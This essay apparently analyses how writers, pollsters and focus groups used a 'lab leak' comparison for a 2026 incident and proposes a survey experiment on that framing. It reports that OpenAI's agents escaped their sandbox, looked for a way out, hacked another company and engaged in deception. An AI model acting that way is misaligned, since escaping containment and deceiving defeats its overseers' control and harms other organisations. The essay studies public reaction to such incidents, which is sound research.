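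The outlet was already covering a laboratory origin for COVID-19 as current news, so Borelli didn't have to persuade its regular readers that careless research can end in disaster. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Etzel (2026) reported in *Pentagon asked for research projects that could have caused COVID* that the virologist Ralph Baric had told Senator Rand Paul that the military's research agency requested risky projects in 2018.

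Borelli would have more trouble persuading a reader like Mike Magee, who writes about health policy. In *The Pandemic Risk of "What I've Never Seen Before"*, Magee calls the same hearing "hostile entrapment" and says medical scientists have largely united behind Fauci. Yet Magee doesn't dismiss a laboratory leak. He cites the WHO's 2025 conclusion that all hypotheses remain on the table, and recalls that Fauci himself encouraged people to keep an open mind. Borelli could therefore lose readers who think a leak is possible but resent the attack on Fauci. The insults add almost nothing to the case for reporting AI incidents, so a writer who wanted those readers could leave the insults out.

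### Rasmussen's virus scenario

Rasmussen has set out her view of COVID-19 in published research. She co-wrote *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter* (Worobey, Levy and colleagues, 2022), which mapped early cases around the market. She also describes *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter*, which examined traces of animals in swabs from the stalls, as work by her group of collaborators.

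In her newsletter article *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, Rasmussen argues that the evidence is incompatible with every version of the laboratory theory proposed so far. She accepts that nobody can prove a leak didn't happen, and says she would change her mind if there were proof that the Wuhan institute had a virus similar enough to be the source of the pandemic virus.

In the same article, she explains why she dislikes how officials use the phrase "lab leak". She writes that when the White House put up its page on the subject, she finally saw that the argument was heading towards the conclusion that, if a leak caused the pandemic, the country should shut the laboratories and would then be safe. She thinks viruses that emerge naturally are a far greater threat. She accuses the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, of using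 the theory as a pretext for gutting his own agency.

Her comparison of AI companies to leaky laboratories came out of a quarrel in which Anthropic had criticised biologists. According to Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, the quarrel began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five examples of researchers using its Claude models to modify viruses. In one, researchers tried to help a dangerous bird flu spread more easily between mammals. In another, they looked for mutations that would help the chikungunya virus evade the immune system, which Amodei called gain-of-function work.

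Several biologists objected. Kristian Andersen, who worked with Rasmussen on the market study, called many of the examples "just basic research" with frightening names. He worried that a company like Anthropic could decide for itself which experiments were too dangerous and shut them down. Rasmussen was harsher. According to Honigsbaum, she wrote that AI people want the public to worry about imaginary bioweapons so that nobody examines the safety of their own products, and called this "an attempt at evading regulation".

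The title of her October article, *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, plays on the proverb about people in glass houses. She complains that biosecurity specialists like to invent "scenarios" when they have no evidence, then writes one of her own in which the events are real and only the viruses are fictional. Numbered laboratories stand in for AI companies. Lab 1 is evidently OpenAI, and Lab 2 is recognisably Anthropic, because she links it to a news story about Anthropic's dispute with the US military.

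An imagined passer-by who knows nothing about virology reacts to each instalment. When Lab 1's viruses leak, the passer-by suggests investigating whether the work can safely continue. Lab 2 then leaks a virus, or perhaps several, and boasts that it can make others too dangerous for most people to know about. The passer-by now wants stricter government regulation. Lab 1's viruses then infect the Australian government, and the passer-by asks for external oversight and wonders whether Congress is still there. Lab 2 complains that bad actors are using its viruses to develop weapons, then says it has done the same with good intentions. The passer-by thinks people might now insist that the labs stop regulating themselves. Labs 3 and 4 also announce leaks, and Labs 1 and 2 say they have had thousands.

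Rasmussen argues that most readers would react much as the passer-by does if virologists behaved like this, so they should react the same way to AI companies or explain the difference. This argument doesn't require any view about where COVID-19 came from. Someone who is sure that it leaked from a laboratory has, if anything, more reason than Rasmussen to accept the argument.

Turning the models into viruses also directs blame effectively. A phrase like "rogue model" makes the model the culprit, but a virus has no intentions, so Rasmussen's version leaves only the companies to blame. It is less accurate, though, because OpenAI's agents looked for a way out and reasoned about what they were doing, and nothing in her scenario corresponds to that. A reader who learned about the breaches from her article would understand the case for outside inspection very well but would know almost nothing about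 misalignment.

The scenario also makes the danger seem more immediate than the breaches did. The passer-by fears that people will die, whereas the AI breaches have mostly damaged servers and wasted people's time. Rasmussen acknowledges that one of the early leaks didn't make anyone very sick. But readers know what a virus can do, and she doesn't show that an escaped model could do anything similar.

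Her description of her own field is a little too flattering. She writes that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks and that they comply with rules at several levels of government. But federal inspectors oversee only work with the most dangerous pathogens, and inspection didn't prevent the smallpox escape in Birmingham. The two fields do differ, but less than she suggests.

She is consistent in citing leaks as a reason to restrain AI companies while objecting when officials cite an alleged leak as a reason to stop virology research. An AI company could also try to use that objection against her, but the AI companies have admitted their breaches, whereas she thinks there is no good evidence of a leak in Wuhan. And her passer-by asks for investigation and oversight, not for the laboratories to close.

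She is most likely to lose readers who blame virologists for the pandemic. They would probably not accept a virologist's assurance that her field is careful, and her manner wouldn't help. In *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* she calls her opponents fascists and jokes that believers in the leak regard her as a minister of propaganda. Readers also need to have followed the AI news closely enough to recognise each breach in the satire.

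### Where the two articles meet

| | Borelli | Rasmussen |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of COVID-19 | Gain-of-function research | Animals at the Huanan market |
| Whom the writer blames for the AI breaches | Developers in general, and the models | The companies |
| What virology contributes | A precedent for Republican regulation | A standard that AI companies don't meet |
| Remedy | Incident reports, oversight of internal systems, later a limit on pace | Investigation and external oversight |
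| Readers at risk | People who respect Fauci | People who distrust virologists |

Borelli is surer than Rasmussen that a laboratory leak can cause a catastrophe, yet Rasmussen blames the AI companies more directly. A writer can evidently believe in a Wuhan leak without judging OpenAI harshly. Neither writer discusses who should pay for the damage, so by responsibility they mostly mean moral blame and a duty to accept supervision.

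Borelli and Rasmussen differ less in their remedies than in their politics. The incident reports Borelli wants resemble those American laboratories already file when a dangerous pathogen gets past a barrier, although he doesn't mention the rules for those reports. The two would disagree about virology itself, because Borelli welcomes Trump's restrictions on gain-of-function research, while Rasmussen warns that officials could read Trump's 2025 order as banning a significant part of all biomedical research.

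Two articles show that people with opposed beliefs about COVID-19 can both use the comparison, but this isn't enough to conclude that it is safe to use with both parties. The articles don't show that either writer's audience accepted the comparison, that a Democrat would read past Borelli's remarks about Fauci, or that the comparison made anyone hold developers responsible. Rasmussen was accusing AI companies of recklessness a month before she wrote her scenario, so she probably chose the comparison because it suited a conclusion she had already reached.

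### A headline, a joke and some alternatives

Other writers used the comparison more casually. A newsletter titled *OpenAI's Lab Leak* appeared in July 2026, the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. The text never returns to the comparison or mentions a virus, so the writer evidently expected readers to understand the phrase.

The newsletter's writer still criticizes OpenAI, faulting its sandbox and monitoring and wishing for "just a touch more contrition". The writer also relays a proposal from Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, that the government should make it a priority to see what companies do with their internal models. Borelli asked for much the same thing a month later. But the writer dismisses much of the public backlash against AI as falsehood and superstition. Both the writer and Borelli used the phrase without wanting to stop AI development.

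A Chinese social-media account aimed the joke at the United States instead. On 26 July 2026, 闻新洞察 (2026) posted a video on the news portal Sina titled *以前都是细菌猴子老鼠跑出实验室，现在AI也能跑出实验室了*. The post remarked that bacteria, monkeys and mice used to escape from laboratories and now AI can too. It congratulated the United States, using a mocking nickname that means "pretty country", and added three thumbs-up symbols.

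The post doesn't mention COVID-19, but it portrays American laboratories as the leaky ones, much as Chinese officials did when they answered the Wuhan accusation by pointing to Fort Detrick. It blames the United States as a whole, and the caption doesn't name OpenAI or propose any remedy. The post is one account's joke, and Sina attached a notice that it represented only its author's views, so it doesn't show what the Chinese government or most Chinese readers think.

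Honigsbaum, who writes about pandemics, thinks the warnings about superintelligent AI echo earlier fears about gain-of-function research, but says he is in no position to judge whether they are overblown. He also mentions the suspicion that AI companies advertise the dangers of their products to attract investment. Because he compares fears instead of accidents, his comparison can lead to either conclusion. A reader who thinks the fears about gain-of-function research were exaggerated may decide the same about AI.

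Many writers described the Hugging Face breach as an escape without calling it a lab leak. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said the models were "breaking out of the test lab", and the Center for AI Safety wrote that they "escaped containment". Even the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) said the model had escaped its "cage" rather than comparing it to a virus.

*Five Things* also discussed payment, which Borelli and Rasmussen did not. It cited an analysis by Gabriel Weil to explain that a human who did what the models did would have broken the law, but that existing laws don't cover an AI. It insisted that some human must still be legally responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive had reportedly asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for better defences, and the newsletter said he shouldn't have had to ask.

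Politicians from both parties put pressure on OpenAI without needing to agree about COVID-19. Senators from each party sent the company separate demands for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. As *Five Things* describes it, the bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their own models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies would also have to report significant incidents and preserve the technical records for investigators, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

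## Message tests with conservative and liberal audiences

While senators of both parties were questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, a consultancy called Engagious was testing the story on ordinary conservatives and liberals to find out which messages about AI risk would persuade them. Its published findings don't use the words "lab leak", but its tests come closer than any others to showing how the two groups react to the story of an AI that escapes.

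### The focus groups of July and August 2026

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious wanted the script to start with problems people already worry about, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and then use the credibility gained to introduce possible catastrophes. The script ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis.

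The first-round script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as a reason to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and the revised script worked with both conservative and liberal men and women.

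If that is right, a speaker may not need a comparison. Comparisons to viruses and reactors are most useful for people who can't picture an AI accident, and speakers have had a real one to describe since July 2026.

The breach reminded participants of science fiction, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The second script had encouraged this by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Engagious doesn't report that anyone mentioned COVID-19, which is mildly reassuring for people who fear that any story about an escape will remind audiences of the pandemic. But its two-page summary leaves out most of what people said, and Engagious wasn't looking for such remarks.

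Participants supported the six policies even before they heard about the breach, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a more frightening story may change what people believe about AI without changing which rules they want. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently.

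### How far to trust the result

Engagious changed several parts of the script at once. Besides adding the breach and the remarks about Hollywood, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly because users didn't think it applied to them. The replacement claim, that AI is dehumanising, scored much better. More news also came out between the two rounds. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from something other than the breach.

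The summary gives no dial scores or number of participants, and focus groups are usually small. Engagious's business is testing messages, and on its website it promises clients that they can proceed with confidence, "knowing that your message will work". The finding may still be correct, but the scores and the number of participants would make it easier to believe.

The summary also doesn't report whether participants blamed OpenAI. It describes the breach as something an agent did. In the policy part of the script, participants did hear the leading companies accused of failing to take safety seriously. But the last group met six days before OpenAI published the best evidence of carelessness, its account of the warnings its staff had missed.

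### Jobs, children and extinction

A larger test from the previous autumn had more discouraging results for messages about catastrophe. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity).

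For each question, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Everyone answered 15 questions and so saw each message about three times. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

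These scores only rank the messages against one another. A person who picks jobs over extinction every time may still take extinction seriously. Three messages are also a very small sample of a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, people would have picked the theme as best about as often as worst.

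Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why talk of extinction fails. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

The third reason fits the Engagious result well. In October 2025 there was no publicly known case of a model breaking out of a test and attacking another company, but there was one nine months later. Engagious also asked whether people found catastrophe believable, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make them act. Both results can be right, and the Engagious script began with jobs and children.

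Trippenbach and colleagues worry that Hollywood films lead people to group AI takeover with superhero villains, whereas Engagious thinks that mentioning Hollywood gave its participants a familiar reference point. Neither tested the effect of film references separately.

The argument from experience is also probably the best argument for bringing up COVID-19. Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, was able to influence public opinion partly because millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, COVID-19 should be a powerful comparison, since nearly everyone lived through it and few Americans remember a chemical leak or smallpox in Birmingham. The comparison is risky, though, because people also remember the political fight over COVID-19.

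Some older evidence suggests that comparing AI to a pandemic can annoy people. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes respondents who objected that war and pandemics matter far more to ordinary people, and warns that such comparisons "might provoke backlash". These respondents already disagreed with the statement, so their objections don't show how common the reaction is. The lab-leak comparison may avoid this reaction, because it concerns how an accident starts and needn't claim that AI is as deadly as a virus.

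### Where the parties agree and differ on AI

Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Overall confidence barely changed, so results that weren't broken down by party would not have shown the shift. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

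The change of president probably contributed to these shifts, though the survey doesn't test this. Rutgers used a non-random online sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but two shifts of more than ten points in opposite directions would be hard to explain by sampling alone. The latest wave ran from 5 July to 1 August, so some people answered before OpenAI admitted the breach and others afterwards.

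Four other polls from 2026 also found that majorities of both parties favour stronger oversight. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, and *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in June. In the autumn, Navigator Research published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) announced a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans.

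| Poll | What people agreed with | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, May | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| Rutgers, July | AI should face strict regulation | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| Navigator Research, October | AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
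| Millman, October | The government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 points |

The gaps in October were larger, perhaps because of the wording. With a Republican in the White House, a Democrat can agree that "the government" does too little partly as a complaint about President Trump. But an off switch is easy to support, especially when the pollster doesn't say how it would work or what it would cost.

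Age often divided people more than party did. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

The parties disagree more about other countries. The AI Policy Institute found the widest party gap over export controls on AI, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

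Engagious heard something similar from conservatives, who worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some of the men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, though most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

The alleged COVID-19 leak was in China, which could affect how Republicans respond to the lab-leak comparison. A Republican who thinks of Wuhan might decide that American AI companies need closer supervision, or might conclude that Chinese laboratories are the real danger and that American companies must stay ahead of them. The comparison could therefore raise fear of AI accidents while lowering support for restraining American companies such as OpenAI.

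Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. A phrase with strong party associations could do more harm to this issue than to one on which everybody has already taken sides.

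The analogy may also have little effect on whom people hold responsible. Millman reports that 71% of Americans don't trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interest when they develop data centres, and even most Republicans distrust them. The question wasn't about accidents, but people this suspicious may blame an AI company for one without hearing the analogy.

### An experiment on the phrase itself

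No published experiment appears to have compared "lab leak" with other descriptions of the same AI accident. The closest large project is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which involved 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024. It explained bias by comparing AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game, among other things, but none of these comparisons involved an escape from a laboratory.

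The Engagious script described an escape without mentioning COVID-19, which is similar to one half of the necessary experiment. The other half would describe the same escape to similar people and mention the pandemic. Researchers could run both halves with the same short news article about the July breach, changing only two sentences between groups.

| Version | The two sentences that vary |
|---|---|
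| COVID-style leak | Critics called it an AI lab leak. They compared it to the laboratory accident that some people believe started the COVID-19 pandemic. |
| Containment failure | Critics called it a containment failure. They compared it to a dangerous microbe getting out of a laboratory through a broken seal. |
| Industrial accident | Critics called it an industrial accident. They compared it to a toxic gas getting out of a chemical plant through a broken valve. |

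A computer would assign each participant one version at random. The main comparison is between the COVID-style leak and the containment failure, because both involve a laboratory but only the first mentions the pandemic. The industrial accident version would show whether a biological comparison has any added effect.

The article should name OpenAI but leave out the warnings its staff missed. In earlier blame experiments, participants rated a developer's blame at around 80 out of 100 once they knew what it had neglected, which leaves little room for wording to raise the rating. A second experiment could add the warnings and test whether any effect of the wording remains.

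Participants would then rate from 0 to 100 to what extent OpenAI caused the harm, how much blame it deserves, and how much of the damage it should pay for. They would also rate their support for specific forms of oversight, such as mandatory incident reports and outside inspection of internal tests, since the conservatives in the Engagious groups reacted differently to specific measures than to regulation in general. They should also say whether American companies ought to slow down if China doesn't. At the end, they should write down what the article reminded them of. If many readers of the containment version write "COVID", leaving the word out of the article isn't enough to avoid the subject.

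Antinyan and colleagues point out that asking people about their politics first can make them answer the rest of the survey as partisans, while asking afterwards lets the story affect how they describe their politics. Researchers would avoid both problems by using a survey company that recorded its members' party weeks earlier.

Researchers also need to know each person's party. Antinyan and colleagues used the politics of each person's state instead, but among people who read no story, residents of Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states had similar political views on average. Comparing states therefore gives only a rough idea of how a story would divide Republicans from Democrats.

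The first version contains both the phrase "lab leak" and the reference to COVID-19, so if it divided readers, researchers wouldn't know which of the two caused the division. A fourth version could use the phrase alone, as the newsletter *OpenAI's Lab Leak* did.

### How many people it would take

The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. They usually measure effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. If ratings of OpenAI's blame on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be 5 points. This is small, but it might matter to a campaigner choosing between two phrases.

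To compare two versions, the usual calculation is:

People per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions have the same effect. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2. The 2 is there because both of the averages being compared are uncertain.

Finding out whether the wording affects the parties differently is harder. Researchers have to work out the effect among Democrats, work it out again among Republicans, and subtract one from the other. That involves four uncertain averages, so the 2 becomes a 4:

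People per party per version = 4 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 784

With two parties of equal size and two versions, the test needs 3,136 people, four times the 784 needed for the simple comparison. Including independents would raise the total.

| What researchers want to detect | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 between two versions | 392 | 784 |
| The same, with all three versions | 392 | 1,176 |
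| A party difference of 0.2 in the effect, with two versions | 784 | 3,136 |
| The same, with all three versions | 784 | 4,704 |
| A party difference of 0.1 in the effect, with two versions | 3,136 | 12,544 |

Even 0.2 may be optimistic for a two-sentence comparison. In the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, an article arguing that COVID-19 came from a laboratory moved readers' beliefs about its origin by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by their margins of error. That article addressed the belief directly, whereas the comparison would have to change an opinion about a different subject.

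Their experiment also shows that a normal-sized study can easily miss a difference between parties. It had 1,071 participants in four groups, 33% of them Republicans and 40% Democrats, or roughly 88 Republicans and 107 Democrats per group. With groups that small, the effect had to differ between the parties by about 0.57 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bolsen and colleagues sensibly left the question of party to larger studies.

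### What would count as polarizing

Researchers would have to decide before seeing the results how much more a comparison must move one party than the other to count as polarizing. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable threshold. The table lists possible effects of the COVID-style version, compared with the containment version, on support for oversight.

| Democrats | Republicans | Average | Polarizing? |
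|---|---|---|---|
| Up 0.2 | Up 0.2 | Up 0.2 | No, it persuades both |
| Down 0.2 | Down 0.2 | Down 0.2 | No, it puts both off |
| Down 0.1 | Up 0.1 | None | Yes, in opposite directions |
| None | Up 0.2 | Up 0.1 | Yes, it moves only Republicans |
| Down 0.2 | None | Down 0.1 | Yes, it moves only Democrats |

An average can completely hide the third case, as it did with views on trade and climate in the experiment by Antinyan and colleagues.

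The fourth case is polarizing by this definition, but a campaigner might welcome it. Democrats already support AI regulation somewhat more than Republicans do, so a phrase that moved only Republicans towards oversight would bring the parties closer. Researchers should report both how differently the parties moved and how far apart they end up.

The starting gap between the parties matters less for blame, because the YouGov poll on the breaches was British and there are no good American figures by party. The comparison could also divide people on one question and not another. Republicans might blame OpenAI more after reading about a COVID-style leak but still oppose giving a government agency power over the company, particularly if the leak reminds them of officials they distrust.

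An experiment with 3,136 people would estimate the party difference to within about 0.14 standard deviations either way. If the estimate were zero, researchers could rule out a difference of 0.2 with reasonable confidence, but a difference of 0.1 would remain possible. Finding no significant difference between the parties therefore wouldn't prove that the comparison is safe.
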